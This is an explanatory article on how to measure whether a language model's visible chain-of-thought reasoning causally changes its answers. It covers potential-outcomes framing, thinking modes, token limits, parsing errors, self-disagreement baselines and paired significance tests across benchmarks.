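# For which tasks does visible reasoning causally change a language model's answers?

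## What does it mean for visible reasoning to change an answer?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. In direct answering, the model gives only the answer to a question. It can also write out some working first, from a sentence to many pages, which is called a chain of thought. The text before the answer then includes the working, so the working can change the answer. It is hard to tell whether this happens on a particular question, because a model can write correct arithmetic and arrive at the number it would have given anyway. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) observed that the reasoning comes before the answer, but "this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one".

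### From worked examples to thinking modes

By 2017, before the practice was called chain of thought, researchers were training models to write out rationales for arithmetic problems. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) also lists the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, intermediate computations that helped models mostly with programs. In January 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a prompt could get models to write out their steps without any training. Prompts at the time usually gave the model a few sample questions with only the answers, and Wei, Wang and colleagues added the steps. One of their test questions concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the sample gave only an answer. When the sample included steps,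 it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

Eight such samples more than doubled the scores of the largest models on GSM8K, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) of grade-school math problems. The gain was tiny or negative on single-step problems, and models much smaller than about 100 billion parameters did not gain at all.

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, left out the worked examples and began the model's reply with the sentence "Let's think step by step". With one OpenAI model, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%, and on MultiArith, an easier arithmetic set, from 17.7% to 78.7%. In the same table, accuracy on CommonsenseQA, which asks about everyday situations, fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

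Developers have since built the reasoning into the models. A reasoning-trained model writes long reasoning by default, usually as a result of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many replies and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a simple version of this method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For its first model, R1-Zero, the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning sat between the right markers. DeepSeek did not tell the model how to reason. During training, the model's replies grew steadily longer, and its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward did not depend on whether the written steps produced the answer.

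Some models can answer with or without visible reasoning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes models with a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode that the user can switch between, and a budget that limits how much the model thinks. A thinking mode is convenient for experiments because researchers can turn reasoning on or off without changing the model.

The reasoning of commercial systems is only partly visible. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, users never get the raw chain of thought; at most they see a summary written by a different model. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and offers summaries, according to its guide *Reasoning models*. Outsiders can still compare a commercial model's answers with and without reasoning if the developer allows reasoning to be turned off, but they cannot edit the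 raw reasoning because it never leaves the company's servers.

### Two outcomes for every question

Medicine has long had the same difficulty. A patient takes a drug and recovers, and to know whether the drug did it one would need to know how the same patient would have fared without it. The potential outcomes framework, which statisticians trace to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and Donald Rubin in 1974, makes that missing comparison explicit. Give every question i, put to one fixed model, two results: Yᵢ(1), the result if the model reasons first, and Yᵢ(0), the result if it answers directly. Score each as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The effect of reasoning on that question is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), which is +1 if reasoning rescues the question, −1 if reasoning spoils it and 0 otherwise. The average effect over N questions is

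τ = (1/N) Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)],

and this is just accuracy with reasoning minus accuracy without.

A patient either receives a treatment or doesn't, so only one of the two outcomes ever happens. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, call this the main difficulty in estimating treatment effects. With a language model, an experimenter can ask a question under one condition, then ask it again under the other in a fresh conversation, where nothing carries over from the first attempt. This gives a paired difference for each question, which a drug trial can never provide.

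The pairing is not perfect, though, because most models pick their tokens partly at random and may answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, under the same conditions. The accuracy effect on a question is therefore the probability of a correct answer with reasoning minus the probability without it. One run in each condition gives only a rough estimate of this difference, and more runs improve it.

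Visible reasoning is also hard to define as a single treatment. The framework normally assumes that a treatment has only one version (Ding 2014, *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference*), but reasoning can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, according to OpenAI's guide. The untreated condition can also include reasoning. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) found that many models write out their working even when asked for the answer alone, and *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports the same of models with thinking disabled. Y(1) and Y(0) are therefore well defined only for a specified model, prompt and settings.

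### An average for each kind of question

The gain from a chain of thought varies so much between tasks that an average across them can mislead. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tested three models with and without a chain of thought and found a mean gain of 60.6 percentage points on GSM8K and 60.5 on MATH, a harder mathematics set. The gain was 3.2 points on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 1.4 on the school science questions of ARC-Challenge. With the four sets weighted equally, the average gain is about 31 points, which is far from the gain on any one of them.

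The remedy is to average within groups of similar questions. Write X for the features of a question, and the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

the expected effect of reasoning among questions whose features take the value x. If τ(x) is 60 points for mathematics problems and 2 for history questions, subject is an effect modifier, a feature along which the effect varies. If long questions and short ones show the same effect, length is not one.

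Many studies distinguish tasks by whether they are symbolic. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) count a problem as symbolic if it is based on a natural and well agreed-upon formal system, as "12 × 4" is. Their example of a non-symbolic problem is the question of where on a river you can hold a cup upright and catch water on a sunny day. It could be forced into formal logic or a physical simulation, but there is no agreed way to do this.

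The features in X must be pre-treatment, meaning they are fixed before the model writes anything. For example, X can include whether the question contains an equals sign, but not whether the model's output does. The reasoning may have put the equals sign in the output, so sorting questions by it partly sorts them by the treatment's effect.

### Three quantities that go by one name

People who ask whether reasoning "changes" answers may mean any of three things, which can give completely different results. Suppose a model answers 100 questions under both conditions and, to rule out chance, always gives the same answer to the same question in the same condition.

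| Answer without reasoning | Answer with reasoning | Questions | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | No |
| Wrong | Right | 15 | Yes |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Yes |
| Wrong | Wrong, but different | 5 | Yes |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | 10 | No |

Without reasoning the model gets 60 + 10 = 70 questions right, and with reasoning it gets 60 + 15 = 75, so the accuracy effect is 5 points. The answer-change rate, the share of questions whose answer differs between the two conditions, is 15 + 10 + 5 = 30 out of 100. The accuracy effect therefore greatly understates how often reasoning changes the answer.

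The answer-change rate is always at least as large as the gain or loss in accuracy, because accuracy cannot change unless answers do, and it can be much larger. It can also be measured where accuracy has no meaning, as with requests for advice or opinions, because telling whether two answers differ does not require knowing which is right.

Reliance on the text is how much the final answer shifts when someone cuts, replaces or alters the written reasoning. It compares one reasoning text with another, whereas the accuracy effect and the answer-change rate compare reasoning with no reasoning. For example, if a model answers 48 to "12 × 4" with or without written reasoning, its accuracy effect and answer-change rate on that question are both zero. If someone then replaces its reasoning with a version that arrives at 46 and the model answers 46, it was relying on the original text too, even though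 that text led to the same answer the model would have given without it.

Lanham and colleagues tested how much a model relies on its reasoning by cutting the text short after successive sentences and recording how often the answer differed from the one given after the full text. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, reasoning raised accuracy by 15 points and the cuts changed many answers. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from China's civil service examination, reasoning raised accuracy by only 1 point, from 42% to 43%, but the model relied on the text more than it did on any of the six remaining tasks. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest continuation of a passage, reasoning lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, but the model still relied on it more than on four tasks where reasoning had raised accuracy. Partial reasoning can mislead a model in ways that the absence of reasoning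 would not, so these figures do not measure how often adding reasoning changes an answer. They do show that a model's reliance on its reasoning cannot be inferred from the change in accuracy.

An answer can depend on written reasoning even when that reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) planted hints in questions and separated the influence that passed through the written reasoning from the influence that bypassed it. Some of a hint's influence passed through the reasoning even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

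### Inert reasoning and cancelling reasoning

Suppose a model scores 70% on a benchmark both with and without reasoning. The reasoning may have no effect, so that for every question, each possible answer is exactly as probable with reasoning as without. It could also have corrected the answers to 20 questions out of 100 and introduced errors on 20 others, leaving the score unchanged.

Statisticians have distinguished between these two for about ninety years. Ding contrasts Neyman's null hypothesis, that the average effect is zero, with Ronald Fisher's, that the effect is zero for every unit. Fisher's hypothesis implies Neyman's, but not the reverse. Inertness as defined here is stricter than Fisher's hypothesis applied to whether each answer is right or wrong, because it also rules out a change from one wrong answer to another.

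A benchmark average doesn't show how many answers reasoning changed, because it adds up the correct answers with and without reasoning before comparing them. In the example of 100 questions, the totals are 70 correct without reasoning and 75 with it. Reasoning must therefore have rescued 5 more questions than it spoiled, and it can have spoiled at most 25, because only 25 are wrong with reasoning. It may have rescued 5 questions and left the other 95 alone, or rescued 30 and spoiled 25, in which case more than half the answers changed, or anything in between. Testing more questions would make the two totals more precise but would not narrow that range.

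Breaking the average into groups helps if the groups are well chosen. Suppose 40 of the 100 questions are calculations, and they include 12 of the 15 rescued questions and 2 of the 10 spoiled ones. The CATE for calculations is then (12 − 2)/40, or +25 points. For the other 60 questions it is (3 − 8)/60, or about −8 points. But a group's CATE can still be zero either because reasoning changed no answers or because it rescued as many as it spoiled. Telling these apart requires comparing the paired results for each question, with enough repeated runs to distinguish a real change from chance.

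Gains and losses from visible reasoning do cancel out in some averages, and the clearest published cases are averages across models. *Qiskit QuantumKatas* (2026), a test of quantum programming, reports average scores of 56.3% with a chain of thought and 55.4% with the default prompt, but models tuned for reasoning tended to gain and the others tended to lose. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* reports an average gain of 1.2 points across its three models, whose individual changes were −28.7, +9.1 and +23.2 points.

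The two explanations lead to opposite decisions. If reasoning is inert on some class of questions, one can turn it off there and save money, since developers charge for reasoning tokens as they do for other output. If its gains and losses cancel, turning it off loses 20 right answers in every 100 questions and gains 20 others. A perfect sorter that sent each question to the condition that suits it would score 90% on the benchmark where both conditions score 70%. No real sorter will be perfect, and one that must decide before the model writes anything can use only pre-treatment features.

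## How is a model compared with and without reasoning?

To sort questions by the effect of reasoning, experimenters must first measure a model's answers with and without it. They create these two conditions in four main ways, and each way estimates a different effect.

### Four ways to vary the reasoning

The simplest way to compare a model with and without reasoning is to change the prompt. Sprague and colleagues told models to think step by step in one condition and to "immediately generate the answer" in the other. The difference in accuracy is the effect of changing the instruction, which equals the effect of reasoning only if the models follow both instructions.

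Asking a model for an explanation can change less than it seems to, because models often explain their answers anyway. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without the added sentence "Provide a complete explanation." The request raised the share of answers with an explanation from 58.3% to 92.8%, or 34.5 points, and raised accuracy by 6.2 points. If the accuracy gain came entirely from the extra explanations, then explaining raised accuracy on those answers by about 18 points (0.062/0.345). That assumption is doubtful, since the request may also have lengthened explanations that models would have written anyway. In addition, 17 of the 38 models reasoned by default before answering in both conditions.

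Switching a model's thinking mode on and off allows a cleaner comparison, because it measures the effect of one setting on one model with one prompt. In *AstroAlertBench*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran five models with thinking on and off on 1,500 alerts from an astronomical survey. The models classified each alert as a supernova, an active galactic nucleus, a variable star, an asteroid or a false detection. In both conditions the prompt asked for a written rationale before the classification, so the experiment measured what thinking adds to a short written argument. Thinking might add more when the prompt asks for only an answer. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) asked for the verdict before the reasons, so the written reasons could not affect the verdict.

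Experimenters can also vary the amount of reasoning and plot the results as a curve. In *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a study that includes questions about images and video, each model wrote one thought of up to 2,048 tokens. The researchers cut this thought off at several points, from 0 to 2,048 tokens, and recorded the model's answer at each. Because the models had no warning of the cut, the curve shows, for example, the effect of the first 256 tokens of a longer thought, which may differ from the effect of a thought planned to take 256 tokens.

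The last method compares a reasoning-trained model with a related model that lacks that training. The difference in their scores includes the effect of the training, which may have taught the model mathematics as well as the habit of writing out steps. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model: one on long reasoning, one on short solutions, and one on a mixture of the two with a switch between them. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the long-reasoning version scored 86.7% and the short-solution version 53.1%, a gap of about 34 points. The mixed version scored 86.1% with long reasoning switched on and 77.4% with it off, a gap of about 9 points.

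Training may explain part of the difference between the 34-point and 9-point gaps, but the mixed version also kept reasoning with its switch off, averaging 2,971 tokens compared with 430 for the short-solution version. On 2024 AIME problems, where the mixed version wrote only 854 tokens with its switch off, the gaps were much closer, at 31 and 24 points.

### The same question, many times

Language models can be tested on different versions of a problem without a pause, unlike patients in some drug trials, who receive two treatments in turn and must wait for the first to wear off. Akimitsu sent every version of every problem to every model five times, for a planned total of 45,600 responses. In a pilot, DeepSeek R1 changed its answer on about one problem in five, even at the setting meant to make outputs repeatable.

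This advantage holds only if the model is the same in both conditions. Akimitsu reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes each request to one of several companies hosting the model. Those hosts may run the model at different numerical precision or with different limits on output length, and developers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Running both conditions through the same host over the same period guards against these differences.

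### Reasoning with thinking turned off

Turning thinking off removes the separate block of reasoning, but the model can still reason in its reply. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B in both modes on the 2024 AIME problems. It averaged 11,395 tokens and got 63.3% right with thinking on, and still averaged 4,062 tokens and got 24.0% right with thinking off. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode, averaged 1,729 tokens and got 6.7% right. In one reply, Qwen3-8B left its reasoning block empty, worked through numbered steps, wrote "Wait — this is not correct" and then gave its answer. The researchers also used another language model as a judge, and it classified 92% to 100% of the replies that three Qwen3 models gave with thinking off as containing reasoning.

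The 39-point gap on AIME is therefore between longer and shorter reasoning. The prompt may be partly responsible for the reasoning that remains with thinking off, because the paper's example prompt includes the instruction to "reason step by step" in both modes. Even the older model's 1,729 tokens are far more than an AIME answer needs, since every answer is a whole number below 1,000. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports similar leakage in Qwen3-4B and proposes giving the two modes separate pathways inside the network. Wang and colleagues instead changed the training, which cut the average MATH500 reply with thinking off from 1,085 tokens to 585, still much longer than a direct answer.

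The measured effect of reasoning can be much smaller when the model is still free to write in the condition without it. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.1 reason about problems from AIME 2025, then answer them with and without that reasoning in front of it. The model got 88% right with the reasoning and 46.3% without it when it could write freely. When the researchers began its reply with "Thus, the answer is" to force an immediate answer, it got 0%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, accuracy with the reasoning was 11 points higher than when the model wrote freely without it, and 32 points higher than when it had to answer immediately. Starting the reply this way rules out leakage, but it also puts the model in an unfamiliar position, which may push its accuracy below that of an ordinary direct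 answer.

Reasoning that leaks into the answer when thinking is off shrinks the measured effect of thinking by different amounts on different tasks. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B wrote about four times as much on AIME as on MATH500, so a difference in the measured effect between the two sets would partly reflect how much reasoning leaked.

### Settings that are low but not off

Some providers do not let users turn reasoning off. For Gemini 3 Flash, Madur used the lowest setting, "minimal", as the condition without thinking, but the model still reasons a little at that setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro does not offer a minimal setting. For Gemini, the study therefore compared minimal thinking with low thinking, and a small difference between the two does not mean that reasoning has little effect.

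The amount of reasoning in the thinking condition also varied about eightyfold between providers. It averaged 33 tokens per call for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 84 for GPT-5.5, 532 for Gemini 3 Flash, 912 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 2,639 for Qwen3.5-397B. If thinking changes one model's answers more than another's, the difference in reasoning length could be the reason.

There is more than one way to run a model without reasoning, and the choice can change its accuracy. *S1Arena-MM* compared turning thinking off with giving models the thinking prompt followed by an empty thought. The models wrote no reasoning in either case, but some were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate with the empty thought. For those models, using the empty thought as the baseline would make the gain from reasoning look larger by the same amount.

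### Reasoning that runs out of room

Requests normally carry a limit on output tokens, and the reasoning and the answer usually share it. A model that reasons up to the limit never reaches its answer. The results from Chen, Xiao and colleagues show what this can do to a comparison:

| Model | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Difference in points | Usable answers with thinking on, out of 1,500 |
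|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.7 | 1,500 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 35.0% | 44.3% | +9.3 | 1,500 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.7% | 51.1% | +7.4 | 1,500 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25.5% | 26.7% | +1.2 | 967 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.3% | 8.4% | −13.9 | 317 |

Chen, Xiao and colleagues suggest that the benefit of thinking depends heavily on model size. But Qwen3.5-4B averaged 16,623 tokens against a limit of 20,000, and nearly four-fifths of its replies had no usable answer. Its score of 8.4% counts all of these as wrong. If they had all been right, the score would have been 87%, so this run is almost no evidence of how well the model would do if it finished its reasoning. The near-tie for Qwen3.5-35B is also doubtful, because more than a third of the answers are missing.

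Leaving out the missing answers does not solve the problem, because the alerts the model finished were not typical. With thinking on, Qwen3.5-4B finished 317 alerts and got about 126 (40%) right, compared with 22.3% with thinking off. But the published accuracies and standard errors for each class imply that 114 of the 317 were variable stars, a class on which the model was already 87% accurate with thinking off. With the same mix of classes, the run with thinking off would have scored about 36%.

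Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, varied the limit itself. With 512 tokens allowed, Qwen3-8B scored 93.1% on GSM8K with thinking off and 56.9% with thinking on. They broke the second figure down with the formula

A(b) = F(b) · α_c + (1 − F(b)) · α_t,

where A(b) is accuracy under a limit of b tokens, F(b) is the share of replies that finish within it, α_c is the accuracy of finished replies and α_t that of unfinished ones. At 512 tokens, 37.4% of replies finished and 99.0% of those were right, compared with 31.8% of the rest: 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%. At 2,048 tokens the two modes drew level. For the same model and questions, the apparent effect of thinking had gone from −36 points to about zero. The 99.0% is no guide to what thinking would score if every reply finished, because easier questions tend to need less reasoning.

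Different tasks also need different token limits. In the same study, thinking caught up at about 512 tokens on evaluating true-or-false expressions, but needed more than 2,048 on questions about what caused an event. A limit between the two could make thinking look useful on the first task and harmful on the second, even if finished reasoning helped equally on both.

When reasoning uses up the token limit before the model answers, one remedy is to give the answer its own limit. In *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), Qwen3-14B hit a 512-token limit on every call of a letter task. The researchers then stopped its thinking at 512 tokens and allowed another 1,500 for the answer, and the share of cut-off replies fell by 97 percentage points. The reasoning could still be cut short, so such an experiment measures the effect of partly finished reasoning.

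### Answers that the program misreads

Most studies score replies with a program, which first has to find the answer in the text. Many of these programs look for a fixed pattern, such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), pattern matching failed on 0.1% of the model Apertus 70B's replies to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and on 21.2% of its replies to GPQA.

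Such failures can make reasoning seem to have an effect when it has none. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time both with and without reasoning, but the program misses one in ten of the answers given with reasoning and none of the others. The scores will be 63% with reasoning and 70% without, so reasoning will seem to lower the score by 7 points. If the program fails more often on one task than another, the effect of reasoning will also seem to differ between the tasks.

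Answers are particularly easy to misread in replies with reasoning. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) notes that reasoning models often depart from the requested format, and its researchers used a language model to extract every answer. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), 47% of the parsing failures came from replies with several contradictory answers, 31% from answers buried in thousands of tokens, and 22% from faults such as endless repetition. That paper's accuracy figures exclude these replies. If long reasoning produces more of them, excluding them makes reasoning look more accurate than it is.

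Scoring rules also differ. In *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026), a correct answer in the wrong format counted as wrong in a first round of scoring but could count as right in a second, while replies over the token limit counted as wrong in both. A scoring program can also credit a model with an answer it never gave. When Nie and colleagues found no marked answer in a cut-off reply, they took the last number in it, so some of the 31.8% may be intermediate results that happened to match the correct answer.

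### Unequal computation

A model runs its whole network again for each new token, so a longer reply takes more computation. In *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a set of tools for testing conversation, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B averaged 344 and 372 output tokens without thinking. With thinking, they averaged 3.7 and 5.5 times as many.

Whether a comparison should control for the extra computation that reasoning uses depends on its purpose. A user deciding whether to turn thinking on wants to weigh the whole effect, including that of the extra computation, against the price. A researcher who believes that the written steps themselves improve the answer has to show that the same amount of computation, used another way, would help less. Sprague and colleagues raised this issue about the small average gain they found outside mathematics and logic, and said that a truly fair comparison would give both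 conditions equal computation.

### Checks for each fault

Researchers can detect leakage by counting the tokens before the answer in both conditions. Total length is not enough, because a model may answer first and explain afterwards. Sprague and colleagues recorded where the answer appeared to check that models told to answer immediately gave it early. The count should include hidden reasoning, which many providers report for billing. Akimitsu found that several models listed as capable of reasoning produced no hidden reasoning by default, while a few others produced thousands of tokens.

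Truncation is easy to detect because the service reports why each reply ended. In Akimitsu's pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro hit the 8,000-token limit on three of six calls. For the main study, Akimitsu raised the limit to 32,000, avoided hosts with lower limits where possible, and retried cut-off calls up to twice. Only 198 of the 45,600 responses went unscored, and they were spread evenly across the conditions. When more responses are missing, researchers can report scores with all of them counted as wrong and then as right, to show the range of possible effects.

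Researchers can find parsing faults by reading a sample of replies. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* reports a manual check of 500 replies, which found that the program had extracted an answer from 98.7% of them. Researchers need to check this rate separately for each condition and task, because a good overall rate can hide a poor one on long replies to hard questions. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* reports truncation and parsing as separate outcomes, which helps show whether a missing answer was cut off or the program failed to extract it.

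One way to test whether the gain from reasoning comes from extra computation is to add a condition that replaces the reasoning with meaningless text of the same length. Chen, Liao and colleagues replaced every token of DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning with a random one. The model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 49.5% with the random tokens, compared with 47.0% with no reasoning and 78.8% with the original reasoning, so the length of the text explains very little of the gain. This control matches the amount of text the model has in front of it when it answers, but not the computation used to generate the reasoning.

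Another version uses the same number of output tokens for repeated direct answers and takes the most common one. If reasoning averages 1,000 tokens and a direct answer takes 10, the control is a vote among 100 direct answers. Voting helps when the right answer is the most common one but the model often misses it by chance. It cannot help on questions where direct answering nearly always gives the same wrong answer, though written steps could.

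## Which differences between tasks are produced by noise or by the scale of measurement?

Even when thinking is fully off in one condition, no reply runs out of tokens, and the scoring program reads every answer correctly, reasoning can falsely appear to help more on one task than on another. This can happen because models answer partly at random, benchmarks have a limited number of questions, and a score of 95% has less room to rise than a score of 50%.

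### How often a model disagrees with itself

If a model answers a question with A in 80% of runs and B in the other 20%, two runs under identical conditions will disagree 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 = 16% for A then B, and the same for B then A). An experimenter who asks the question once with reasoning and once without will therefore record a changed answer 32% of the time even if reasoning has no effect on the answer.

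An answer-change rate therefore needs a baseline, which is the rate at which the model disagrees with itself. That rate can differ between the two conditions, so the experimenter should run each condition twice and average the two rates. Write pₐ for the probability of answer a without reasoning and qₐ for its probability with reasoning. The expected answer-change rate minus this baseline is

(1 − Σ pₐqₐ) − ½[(1 − Σ pₐ²) + (1 − Σ qₐ²)] = ½ Σ (pₐ − qₐ)².

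The right-hand side is zero only if reasoning is inert, meaning that every answer is exactly as probable with reasoning as without. Suppose reasoning makes the model in the example always answer A. Answers with and without reasoning then differ in 20% of pairs, while two direct answers differ in 32%. An experimenter who used 32% as the baseline would wrongly conclude that reasoning changed nothing. The correct baseline is the average of the rates within each condition, (32% + 0%)/2 = 16%, and the remaining 4 points indicate a real effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a check of this kind, a "null test" that compares two samples from the same model, so the true effect is known to be zero.

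Raw answer-change rates are hard to compare between models because some models answer far more consistently than others. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning-trained models 1,037 multiple-choice questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), five times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer all five times on 93.7% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 did so on 35.3%. When Ku shuffled the order of the answer options, the small model lost 150 questions it had answered correctly and gained 158 others, so 30% of its results changed between right and wrong while its score rose by less than a point. Random answering is enough to produce counts like these, which could be mistaken in an experiment on reasoning for large gains and losses that cancel out.

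### Counting the questions that change

Random answering also moves the total score. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, notes that one model tested twice can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models. Comparing the conditions question by question removes some of this noise. As Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains, the variance of the difference between two average scores A and B on the same n questions is

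[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)]/n,

where Var(A) and Var(B) measure how much the scores vary from question to question. The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the same questions tend to be hard in both conditions. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated ignores this term and makes the result look less certain than it is.

When each answer is simply right or wrong, McNemar's test is a standard way to do the paired comparison. It uses only the questions that a model gets right in one condition and wrong in the other. If reasoning has no average effect, each of these questions is as likely to be a gain as a loss. Ku applied the test to two models whose thinking could be turned off. On the 77 questions of the April 2025 LSAT, thinking gained GPT-5 four questions and lost none, an improvement of 5.2 percentage points. If thinking had no average effect, the probability of a split at least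 this uneven would be 2 × (½)⁴ = 0.125. This p value is above the conventional .05 threshold for statistical significance.

GPT-5 missed five of the 77 questions with thinking off. Even if thinking had corrected all five and introduced no errors, p would have been 2 × (½)⁵ = 0.0625, so no gain on this test could have been significant. On the 1,037 questions from ten earlier tests, thinking corrected 38 wrong answers and introduced 3 errors. The improvement was smaller, at 3.4 points, but p was below .001.

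Repeating each question reduces the noise from randomness in the model's answers, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls prediction noise. It does not reduce data noise, the paper's term for noise from the sample of questions. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question in each condition reduces the smallest difference that the experiment can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. When the model answers directly, an experimenter with access to its token probabilities can read the probability of each option and needs no repeats. This doesn't work when the model reasons first, because the answer depends on the reasoning, which can vary from one run to the next.

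Miller advises against setting the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero to reduce noise. At temperature zero, a model that was right 60% of the time on a true-or-false question becomes right every time, and one that was right 40% of the time becomes wrong every time. This turns the randomness within each question into larger differences between questions, which repeated runs cannot average away.

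McNemar's test accounts for chance but not for a systematic difference between two batches of runs. Ku ran GPT-5 on the 1,037 questions again for another experiment, also with thinking on. The first run of that experiment had 28 errors, compared with 12 in the run used to measure the effect of thinking. Chance would produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time, even if the two runs had no errors in common. Ku does not say whether the settings matched. Using the run with 28 errors would have reduced the measured gain from thinking from 3.4 points to 1.8. On the 77 questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 98.7% in one run with thinking on and 93.5% in another, a difference as large as GPT-5's entire gain from thinking.

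### Significant on one task and not on another

Ku also divided the 1,037 questions by section of the test:

| Model | Section | Questions | Gained with thinking | Lost with thinking | Gain in points | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Logical reasoning | 633 | 26 | 2 | 3.8 | < .001 |
| GPT-5 | Reading comprehension | 404 | 12 | 1 | 2.7 | .003 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Logical reasoning | 633 | 28 | 3 | 3.9 | < .001 |
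| Claude Opus 4 | Reading comprehension | 404 | 5 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Ku takes the pattern to suggest that thinking helps logical inference more than text comprehension. For Claude Opus 4, the gain is significant in one section and close to zero in the other, but that alone does not establish that the two gains differ.

Andrew Gelman gave an example in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* (2005) of two experiments that estimate effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The standard error is the typical size of the error that chance introduces, and an estimate is significant if it is about two standard errors or more from zero. The first effect is significant and the second is not. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so it could easily be due to chance. Gelman added in *It’s not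 just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) that two runs of the same experiment can produce p = .2 and p = .005.

The mistake is common. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* examined studies of whether a treatment affects males and females differently, and found that researchers tested the difference itself only 29% of the time. In the rest, researchers most often pointed out that the effect was significant in one sex and not in the other. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which gives guidance on reporting medical trials, asks researchers to estimate the difference between subgroup effects, with a confidence interval.

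The test that would show a difference, known as a test of interaction, divides the difference between the two effects by its standard error:

z = (d₁ − d₂)/√(SE₁² + SE₂²).

A difference between two effects is significant if z, the difference divided by its standard error, is above about 2 or below about −2. For n paired right-or-wrong results with b gains and c losses, the standard error of each effect is √[b + c − (b − c)²/n]/n. Ku's counts for Claude Opus 4 give a gain of 3.9 points (standard error 0.9) in logical reasoning and 0.2 points (standard error 0.7) in reading comprehension. The difference is 3.7 points and z is 3.2, so the two gains very probably differ. For GPT-5 the difference is 1.1 points and z is 0.9, so its results are compatible with thinking helping equally in both sections.

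The results also don't establish that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 respond differently to thinking, even though the difference between sections is significant for Claude Opus 4 and not for GPT-5. The two models' differences are 2.6 points apart, with a standard error of about 1.7 if their results are independent. The resulting z of 1.6 is too small to be significant.

### Four times as many questions

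Tests of interaction need much more data than tests of an average effect. If an experiment has N questions and the paired differences have a standard deviation of σ, the average effect has a standard error of σ/√N. If the questions are split into two equal halves, the estimated effect in each half has a variance of σ²/(N/2) = 2σ²/N. The difference between the two estimates has a variance of 4σ²/N, the sum of their variances, so its standard error is 2σ/√N, twice that of the average effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so estimating the difference as precisely as the average effect takes four times as many questions.

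Miller calculates that about 969 questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time, if their answers have no randomness and their scores have a correlation of 0.5. Under the same assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference in the effect of reasoning between two halves of a benchmark would take about 3,900 questions. Groups of unequal size require even more. *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power* (Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues, 2013) gives a variance formula proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)], where p is the share of subjects in the first group. If one group has only 10% of the questions, the comparison needs 2.8 times as many questions as with an even split.

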